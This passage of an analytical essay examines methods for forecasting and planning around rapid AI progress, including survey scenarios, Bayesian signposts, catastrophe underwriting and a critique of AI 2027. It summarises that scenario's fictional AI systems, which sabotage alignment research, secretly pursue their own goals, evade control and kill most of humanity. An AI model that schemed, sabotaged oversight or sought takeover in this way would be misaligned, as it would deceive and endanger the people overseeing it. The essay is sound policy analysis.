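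The survey also covers how well a policy would work in each scenario, which a list of scenarios leaves the planner to estimate. The median economist expected retraining grants to raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 points unconditionally and by 1 point in the rapid scenario. These are rough estimates of L(*a*, *s*) from the same people who supplied p(*s*). Several economists added that job losses in the rapid scenario might overwhelm retraining.

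### How an average hides the rapid case

The three conditional forecasts should roughly average out to the unconditional one. For growth in 2045–2049 they do:

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.8 + 0.14 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

The unconditional forecast is 2.5%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the probabilities are means and the growth rates are medians, and the weighted average of the scenario medians doesn't necessarily equal the unconditional median.

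Now suppose the economists decide that rapid progress is twice as likely as they thought, and take the extra 14 percentage points from the moderate scenario. The average rises from about 2.6% to 2.7%, a change smaller than the usual differences between forecasters. Anyone who follows only the headline forecast would conclude that little had happened, but the agency with the emergency team would see that the one scenario it is preparing for had become twice as likely.

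The same happens with participation. Doubling the odds of the rapid scenario lowers the weighted average by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 750,000 people at today's adult population. If the rapid scenario occurs, participation is 3.3 points below the unconditional forecast, or about nine million people.

Averages also mislead when losses grow faster than the outcome does. For example, a welfare fund that copes as long as participation stays above 54% would survive both the unconditional forecast of 58.3% and the rapid scenario's median of 55.0%. At 45.5%, the bottom of the rapid scenario's interval, it would have about 23 million more non-workers than it could support. The planner therefore needs to know the extreme scenario's probability and the range of outcomes within it, which is wider than the unconditional range. For growth to 2030, the standard deviation of the pooled forecasts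 is 2.0 points in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.5 points unconditionally.

Forecasting models tend to leave out extreme cases. In a Dutch central bank working paper, *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026) point out that outcomes near the baseline seem the obvious ones to include in a risk assessment, while unprecedented events don't appear in the data behind the model. When they ran financial stress scenarios for the euro area through several models, the larger models that fitted past data better tended to produce a narrower range of outcomes. An analyst who picks the best-fitting model may therefore pick the one least able to show an extreme.

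Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, make the separation mathematical. They borrow a model from insurance in which the state of affairs at time *t* is

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The first term is a steady trend and the second is everyday noise. The Zs are the losses from sudden catastrophes, and N is the number of catastrophes so far. Because the terms are added together, an analyst can study the catastrophes without first estimating the trend. This works well for a cyberattack that blacks out a city, but less well for a take-off, which would probably change the trend α.

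Forecasting the rapid scenario separately still misses some of the danger. The economists' unconditional interval implies a 10% chance that participation in 2050 will be 50% or lower. The median in the rapid scenario is 55%, so fewer than half of the rapid futures can be that bad, and they account for at most 7 of those 10 percentage points. At least 3 must come from futures in which AI progress by 2030 was slow or moderate, though the exact split is uncertain because this calculation again mixes means and medians. A planner who fears mass withdrawal from work should look for everything that could cause it, as in a reverse stress test, rather than examine only the rapid scenario.

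### What the forecasters disagree about

People who expect different growth rates might disagree about how capable AI will become or about how it will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues wanted to know which disagreement matters more. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people mainly disagreed about AI's capabilities and largely agreed on the economics.

They used a standard identity. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

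Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first part is the spread of outcomes inside the scenarios, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. They then split each part again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them. For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the results were:

| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
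| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement that arises from the scenarios' odds | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economics was thus about fifty times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI. For participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios rose to 40% of the total. Most of the rest was the economists' uncertainty about their own answers, which was greater than their disagreement with one another.

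This is good evidence against Cunningham's claim, at least for these economists. But the result is partly due to their modest conditional forecasts. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario 7% and another gives it 20%, with the difference taken from the moderate scenario. If both expect growth of 2.8% in the moderate scenario and 3.5% in the rapid one, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 point. If both expected 20% growth in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would differ by more than 2 points, and the dispute would be about AI. Disagreement about the odds looks unimportant here because these respondents don't think the rapid scenario would change growth very much. The odds could still determine what a planner should do, since a plan can do very badly in a scenario that barely changes average growth.

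The calculation also involved some guesswork, because the researchers had to fit a curve to each person's three percentiles and infer the spread of the slow and moderate cases, which nobody had given directly. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, depending on the question, and the researchers dropped them.

### Did respondents grasp the rapid scenario?

A conditional forecast is of little use if the forecaster can't imagine the condition. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, at the same cost or less. The median economist forecast 3.5% growth and 6% unemployment under this scenario, and no group forecast anything close to the 30% annual growth discussed in some of the literature. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that respondents read the description but still forecast a slightly better version of the present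 economy.

Some of the detailed answers support this suspicion. The economists expected white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, the same share as today. Their ranking of occupations by expected employment growth to 2030 didn't change significantly when they assumed the rapid scenario, though few economists rated each occupation. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stuck too closely to it.

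They also report that the respondents who departed from the scenario's wording mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They think this shows that people broadly understood the scenarios in the same way. They may be right, but it also shows that some people answered an easier question than the one they were asked, because a world without good robots has many more jobs left for humans.

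The economists' most common reason for their low numbers was that powerful technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and the personal computer did. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Their other answers partly fit this view. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, rising to 62% in 2050. The 2030 figure is still more than twice their unconditional forecast of 10%, so they probably took the scenario into account at least somewhat.

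The survey's design may explain some of the rest. The scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030, but the long-range questions are about 2050. Even if AI progress is slow until 2030, AI could reach the rapid scenario's abilities by 2035 and have fifteen years to spread. A forecaster who expects that should give fairly similar answers for 2050 in all three scenarios. But this can't explain why the 2030 forecasts are also so close together.

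People with more AI expertise give higher forecasts, but they still disagree with one another. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 was 5.3%, and a quarter of them gave a central estimate of 10% or more. The median among superforecasters, who have the best record on other subjects, was 4.0%.

Planners should treat the 3.5% as weak evidence about what a real take-off would do to the economy. The objection weakens the 14% less, because judging whether AI will reach a described level is easier than working out everything that would follow. It also doesn't count against conditional forecasting in general. Researchers could ask about the intermediate steps, such as how many firms would replace staff within two years and how quickly factories could build robots, and check whether the growth forecast follows from the answers. They could also ask respondents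 to describe an ordinary working day in the rapid scenario before giving any numbers, to see which of them had pictured it.

### Questions that show which scenario is coming

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to use it. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way around this in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*. (Tetlock also co-wrote the economists' study.) Planners write several contrasting scenarios, then work backwards from each one to a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would tend to differ depending on which scenario was approaching. Forecasters put probabilities on these questions, and the planners read the answers together, since no single answer is strong evidence for a scenario.

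Suppose one question is whether any company will sell 100,000 household robots in a year by the end of 2027. The planners judge that this has a 90% chance of happening if the world is heading for the rapid scenario and a 45% chance if it isn't. If the rapid scenario has a probability of 14%, the question should have a probability of

0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.45 ≈ 51%

If a group of good forecasters gives 60% instead, the planners learn before anyone has sold the robots that one of their estimates must change. Either the rapid scenario has a probability of about one in three, or they were wrong about how strongly robot sales point to it.

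Under Bayes' rule, a yes answer doubles the odds of the rapid scenario (0.90/0.45 = 2), which raises its probability from 14% to about 25%. Yes answers to three such questions would raise it from 14% to 57%.

But that last step assumes that the three answers are independent evidence. If one advance in robot training explains all three, they count for little more than one answer, and the right figure is closer to 25%. The planners also have to guess the 90% and the 45%, and even perfect accuracy on short-range questions wouldn't show that those guesses were right. Forecasters could predict robot sales perfectly and still tell a government nothing about take-off, if household robots have little to do with it.

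### Weighting scenarios against a reference forecast

Central banks often have both a set of scenarios and a statistical forecast, but no agreed way to combine them. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), offers one. As Kwakkel and colleagues describe it, the analyst starts with scenarios that each contain a single path for growth or inflation, and with a reference forecast that gives a full range of outcomes for the same variables. The analyst uses random draws from the reference forecast to turn each path into a range, adjusts these ranges towards the baseline, and then weights the scenarios so that their mixture matches the reference forecast as closely as possible. The weights serve as the scenarios' likelihoods. A "backstop" scenario covers futures that nobody wrote down.

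The adjustment, called entropic tilting, changes a distribution as little as possible while making it meet a condition, such as a given average. If a scenario with growth x had weight p, its new weight is proportional to p × e^(λx), where λ is chosen to produce the required average.

Kwakkel and colleagues warn that this pull towards the baseline may dampen extreme outcomes. A simplified version of the calculation uses the economists' three scenarios for 2045–2049. Their weights of 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid give average growth of 2.6%. If the reference forecast is 2.2%, tilting the weights to match it changes them to 77%, 22% and 2%. A difference of 0.4 points in average growth therefore cuts the probability of the rapid scenario, the one the planner was worried about, from 14% to 2%.

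This may be reasonable for an ordinary recession, because the reference model is based on data that include many recessions. For AI, the reference forecast is the least trustworthy part, because it is based on decades without a take-off. Karger and colleagues put the typical official and private forecast of long-run US growth at 1.7%. That is lower than the median economist expects even in the slow scenario, so no mixture of the three scenarios could match it.

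The method is still useful for exposing this kind of contradiction. A finance ministry that uses a 1.7% growth forecast for its budget and tells its AI team to assume a 14% chance of rapid progress should find out why the two are inconsistent. It could also reverse the exercise by fixing the probability of the rapid scenario at 14% and seeing how far the budget forecast has to move.

### One group writes the catastrophe and another prices it

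The US government already sends insurers invented disasters. In one of them, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over the city, and the insurers have to estimate what they would pay out. It is a stress test, because the government asks about the losses and not about the odds. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for advanced AI, but with the odds included. Their procedure has six steps:

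1. An agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters also watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
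6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The story should include at least one point at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so planners have something to act on. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The authors suggest that a system for detecting suspicious requests to the AI could have triggered a search of laboratories before the attack.

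The estimate is the event's frequency multiplied by its average loss. If underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and put the damage at $100 billion, it adds $0.5 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who looks only at past disasters would probably miss it. If she had a 20% chance of thinking of it, she would understate the expected loss by $0.4 billion a year on average.

The writers and the underwriters have to be separate groups because people who spend their days imagining catastrophes may come to find them likely. If the same people set the odds, one frightening story could push the total past the level at which a regulator bans a technology. Independent underwriters can judge that the story will almost never happen, but only if they are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that anxious underwriters would make the estimate wrong, and that a false alarm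 is more likely in the early rounds.

The underwriters also have nothing to check their answers against. The model optimistically assumes that their errors about the size of the loss cancel out on average and only make the total less precise. But if the underwriters all trained on hurricanes and data breaches, they may all be wrong about AI in the same direction, and a hundred more scenarios wouldn't reveal the error.

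Another difficulty is that a precise scenario helps an insurer estimate the damage, but underwriters can only give useful odds for the broader class of events it belongs to. The total risk they estimate then depends on how broadly they define that class. It also leaves out events nobody has imagined, so a long list of scenarios with odds could make a government more confident than it should be.

An annual frequency also doesn't suit an event that can happen only once. An underwriter can sensibly ask how often AI-assisted attacks on power grids might occur, but "one take-off every 50 years" would be an odd estimate. The procedure is therefore more useful for pricing disasters that might happen during very fast AI progress than for estimating whether that progress will come.

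## The case for one detailed best-guess story: AI 2027

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, write one detailed account of a future they expect, at least in outline. They use it both as a forecast and to test whether plans for AI would work. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, want one group to write a scenario and another to estimate its probability.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents its authors' "best guess" at how superhuman AI might arrive, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". They thought claims about the future were often too vague, so they tried to be concrete even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland adds that a concrete scenario gives critics something specific to disagree with and helps people who agree with it to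 set priorities. He also says more people will read a story to the end than an abstract argument.

### The plot

The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. AI agents gradually improve, mainly at coding, and by early 2026 they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027 they nearly automate coding. China then steals OpenBrain's model, which tightens the race between China and the United States. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year.

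Meanwhile, the AI systems develop their own goals. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone resigns and leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

At this point the story splits in two. In the "race" ending, which AI 2027 treats as more likely, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and companies and the government come to depend on them. From 2028, robots build more robots. The US and China make a deal to end their rivalry, but the AI systems on both sides are secretly working for themselves, and in 2030 these systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of developing AI. Its lead is only a few months, so it can't be sure that the change has worked, but by luck it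 has.

### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined later that year, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew on trends, wargames and comments from experts. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They had no particular ending in mind, and added the hopeful one afterwards.

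A best guess in this sense isn't a chain of the likeliest events. Lifland told AXRP to imagine that something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest event will describe a future with no strange events at all. But the chance of at least one in three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

Lifland and his co-authors therefore tried to include a realistic number of surprises, though he thinks they should probably have included more. Each particular surprise is unlikely. He recalls that they gave the AI's exact goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But for the broad points, such as the timing, the misaligned AI and the government's involvement, they tried to choose what they thought most likely.

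### Why 2027?

When the writing of AI 2027 began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038, so Lifland drafted a story set eleven years before his median. By publication, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's to 2031.

They kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and close to the others'. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that it would have been "annoying to change". In the same post, Alexander suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast.

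The most likely year can easily fall in the fastest fifth of a forecast, as 2028 did in the invented AGI distribution earlier. *AI 2027* can therefore serve as a stress test as well as a forecast, because its pace is severe by its authors' own standards. But a planner who takes "best guess" to mean "more likely than not" will greatly overestimate the scenario's probability.

### Marking the story against events

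If a story gives dates, anyone can compare it with real events as time passes. Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly following the story, estimates how fast they are moving compared with it, and stretches or shrinks the rest of the timetable to match. At 75% of the story's pace, for example, an event dated 24 months after publication would happen after 32 months.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 65%, and in August the project raised this to 70–90%. The authors thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, and that they were about right to put China's best models six months behind America's. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by then, but the authors have seen no sign of this. Their worst numerical error was about public awareness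 of AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

The overall pace depends on which measures are included. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came mainly from measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. By the authors' own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the speed-up to AI research that AI 2027 had predicted for that point. AI companies' revenue was closer, at 80% of the prediction. In August the authors explained that part of the shortfall in research speed-up arose because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, so the world had started behind the scenario on this measure.

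This marking is useful, but it is self-assessment and mostly covers the parts of the story that are easy to measure. Data centres could go up exactly on schedule without AI having any hidden goals. A government planning for the story's "race" ending would need to know about the goals much more than about the data centres.

### Writing out a world in which a policy works

The authors also wanted to write a slowdown ending that would still go well if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while but couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it needed geopolitical assumptions they found hard to make. This result is useful to anyone who plans to slow down when warning signs appear, since the plan may work only if a few months are enough. But it could also mean that the authors hadn't yet thought of the right policy.

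*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, turns scenario writing into a method for testing policies. The person proposing a policy writes a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every country, company and official is already doing whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If somebody is passing up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the story. If nobody can finish the scenario, that counts against the proposal.

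Some proposals fail early, when their supporters have to fill in the details. For example, a politician who wants to "beat China" to AGI has to say what America would do with its lead during the year before China catches up. A minister who wants to retrain office workers has to say which jobs they will move into and how soon AI will be able to do those too.

The group found a problem in its own plans this way. It wanted its next scenario to include an agreement between the US and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, an AI better at programming than the best people. Each government would benefit if the other paused, and might benefit even more if it secretly carried on. Each would suspect the other of planning to do so. A robust agreement would therefore be much harder without a way to check what the other side's data centres were doing, and much of the technology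 for that did not exist. The group went back to an earlier point in its story and added a crash programme to develop that technology, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". It also changed its policy priorities in real life.

A list of recommendations could have included both the pause and the technology without showing that the technology had to come well before the pause. This order also makes the date of AGI important. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology would take one or two years to get ready. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all of a company's coding was mid-2028, so a two-year programme would have had to start almost immediately.

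The second example places liability law, which makes companies pay for harm that their AI causes, in the world of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, but doesn't know whether Agent-4 is on its side. DeepCent, a Chinese company, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps going, it could lose control of Agent-4, and if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this decision. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally, so no customers could sue, and if the AI takes over, there may be no courts. The law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't end the race between the two companies.

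The authors accept that supporters of liability might be more worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still function, or might want the law as one part of a larger package. For a modest policy like this, they suggest that supporters find a scenario in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much it differs from the future they usually expect.

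A liability law does little in *AI 2027*, but it might do a lot in a future like the UK government's Open Frontier scenario, where misuse is the main danger. Whether the law is worth passing depends on how likely each future is, and we can't learn that from more detail about OpenBrain.

### How this differs from other scenario work

The AI Futures Project distinguishes scenario scrutiny, which checks and improves a single plan, from scenario planning, which explores a range of futures and prepares for different contingencies.

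It also differs from the Federal Reserve's stress test in being much easier to pass. The Fed chooses the recession that banks have to survive, whereas someone defending a pause can choose any plausible future in which the pause works. The liability example is more like an ordinary stress test, because the authors had already written the scenario. The group accepts that passing isn't enough, and compares the scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A blueprint doesn't win the firm the contract, but a client can reasonably turn away a firm that doesn't have one.

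AI 2027 acknowledges that telling a detailed story has drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details because a story doesn't show which events its writer is sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on. A story also takes much longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy policymakers. Writing one may make its writers more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped.

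The fourth drawback, which the group thinks may be the biggest, is becoming too attached to one scenario. Even a best guess can be unlikely, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily picture. The group's answer is to write many different scenarios and look for policies that also work in other plausible futures. This resembles the Government Office for Science's search for robust actions, so the two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to.

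### The promised policy scenario

The AI Futures Project published its own attempt at a full plan, the 90-page *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, according to Hamamoto's company column *What Is AI 2040?*. *AI 2040* calls its scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, called Plan A, the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors expect this to account for 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China cheats and trains a dangerous AI on the other 1.5%, and calculate that this AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two governments have to use that time well. In the story, the governments let AI improve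 until it matches the best human experts, pause there in the mid-2030s, and set it to work on making more powerful AI safe.

This is a good use of scenario scrutiny, because searching for the most damaging way to break the deal produced a deadline. But Plan A is much easier on the American government. It assumes that America has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests. Any recommendation to a government has to assume that the government follows it, but this one needs several presidents in a row to stick to a deal with China. Alexander himself points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and it was the US that withdrew. The hope is that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and politicians make better decisions, which is a lot to expect from a technology that the plan treats as potentially dangerous.

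### The objections to the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with several research supplements, including a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A computational physicist went through the model's code and published a long critique of the model.

One version of the model uses METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the model calculates how long it will take to reach the level needed for superhuman coding. Lifland set this level at tasks that take a person ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, his collaborator on the model, set it at a month and a half. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance that every later doubling would also take 4.5 months, and about the same chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before.

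If each doubling is 10% shorter, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed. With a working year of 2,000 hours, and without the model's other adjustments, the two curves give these results:

| Starting horizon and target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
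| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that can do only 15 nanoseconds of work is less than four years from doing ten-year projects. This result depends mostly on the 10% figure, yet the model treated that figure as exact. The critic argued that nothing justified this particular curve.

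There is a reasonable case for some acceleration. A person who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may take more new skills. But this doesn't show that each doubling should be 10% shorter rather than 2% or 20%. Another of the forecasters' arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them, counts against acceleration. If older models were released longer after training, then measuring progress by release dates makes it look faster than it was.

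The critic also objected that presenting a gripping story with graphs, code and the names of expert reviewers made it look more rigorous than the model justified.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out. He accepted some of its points, agreed to drop the argument about release dates and promised other changes, but still disagreed about method. The AI Futures Project records that his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In December the project replaced the model with one that predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

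He had never fully trusted the old model. Its estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he assumed the model had faults he hadn't found.

Lifland's account to AXRP partly supports the critic on presentation. The story used the forecasts of computing power directly. The timeline forecast came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so it mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. The original reason for choosing 2027 was Kokotajlo's intuition that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Flaws in the timeline model therefore don't refute the story, but the model gave the 2027 date less support than a reader would have assumed.

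### How the press misread it

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for the end of the world. For example, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine *Inc.*, claimed that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the AI 2027 story, AI kills people in only one of the two endings, and it does so in 2030.

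The AI Futures Project listed this article with others from the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some of the articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several made the mode-and-median mistake described earlier and mistook Lifland's default settings on the model's website for Kokotajlo's.

Here is how much difference this makes:

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
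| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dates in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The 2027 in the first row is a most likely year. The 2034 is a date for superintelligence, which comes after AGI, and was produced by running the model once with every setting at its median. Even for the same milestone, a single run like this can give a different date from the median of many runs with varied settings. The authors had moved their dates back, but by about half as much as the articles suggested.

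The mistake spread abroad. In Croatia, Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* claimed in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. The article added that the new forecast no longer included a catastrophe, but the new model couldn't have included one because it only predicts what AI will be able to do. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*'s, explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members expected later dates, but it still contrasted 2027 with 2034.

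The authors contributed to this confusion by putting the mode in the title. They admit they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They added a note about the mode to the top of *AI 2027* only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### The forecasts in 2026

The authors' forecasts have since moved back towards 2027. These are their medians for AGI, which they define strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

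| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates are approximate because the AI Futures Project said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. It gave exact dates for an *automated coder*, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasts moved mainly because AI had progressed faster on long coding tasks than the two forecasters had expected.

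In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought AI currently made coding about twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

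All the methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, since the same few people guessed the inputs to each method.

The August update also made the forecast dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down and AGI arrives late, the delay won't be evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

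The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

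They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If so, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the story. But METR also wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. AI's share would then be about 1.2 times, less than the story's 1.5 times for software progress in early 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

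The authors now believe that a drastic advance in AI will probably happen in 2027, as some newspapers wrongly implied they believed in 2025. That would leave very little time for their own plan. If verification technology takes one or two years to develop, a programme that started in November 2026 would finish between late 2027 and late 2028, probably after the AI that the pause was supposed to prevent arrives.

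## Whether the odds of very fast AI progress can be estimated

*AI 2027* forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, would arrive in 2027 unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevented it. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. The UK's Government Office for Science doubts that calculating such odds would help. A forecaster can defend an estimate with either a record of accurate forecasts or a model of how a take-off would work. For AI, the record is short and mixed, and nobody has measured the most important part of the model well.

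### Checking a small probability

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a 1% chance, and a critic claims that such events really happen 3% of the time. To reject the critic's figure at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the forecaster needs about 100 independent questions to resolve without a single event, because

0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.049

Even if the 1% is exactly right, the chance of seeing no event in 99 questions is only 37%, so the test will probably have to run longer. It is also hard for a critic to show that the 1% is too low. Four events in 100 questions would be enough to reject it, but if the true rate is 3%, the chance of seeing four or more is only about 35%. A planner whose break-even probability is 2% needs to know whether the 1% or the 3% is right.

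Larger probabilities are easier to check. If ten questions each asked about a different event and none occurred, that would be enough to reject a rate of 28%, which is double the economists' figure for rapid progress. But take-off can happen at most once. If one forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2030, another gives it 5%, and 2030 passes without a take-off, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one. If take-off does happen by then, the evidence favours the first by four to one, but it comes too late to help with planning.

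So anyone who wants to know whether to trust these forecasters has to look at how they did on other questions.

### The record on AI questions

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to do:

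| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the superforecasters' errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying their odds gives a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, but that calculation would be valid only if the questions were independent.

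The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Since they don't underestimate progress in every technology, their AI forecasts can't be corrected by assuming that technology generally advances faster than they expect.

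Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians weren't clearly more accurate than the trend algorithm. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms.

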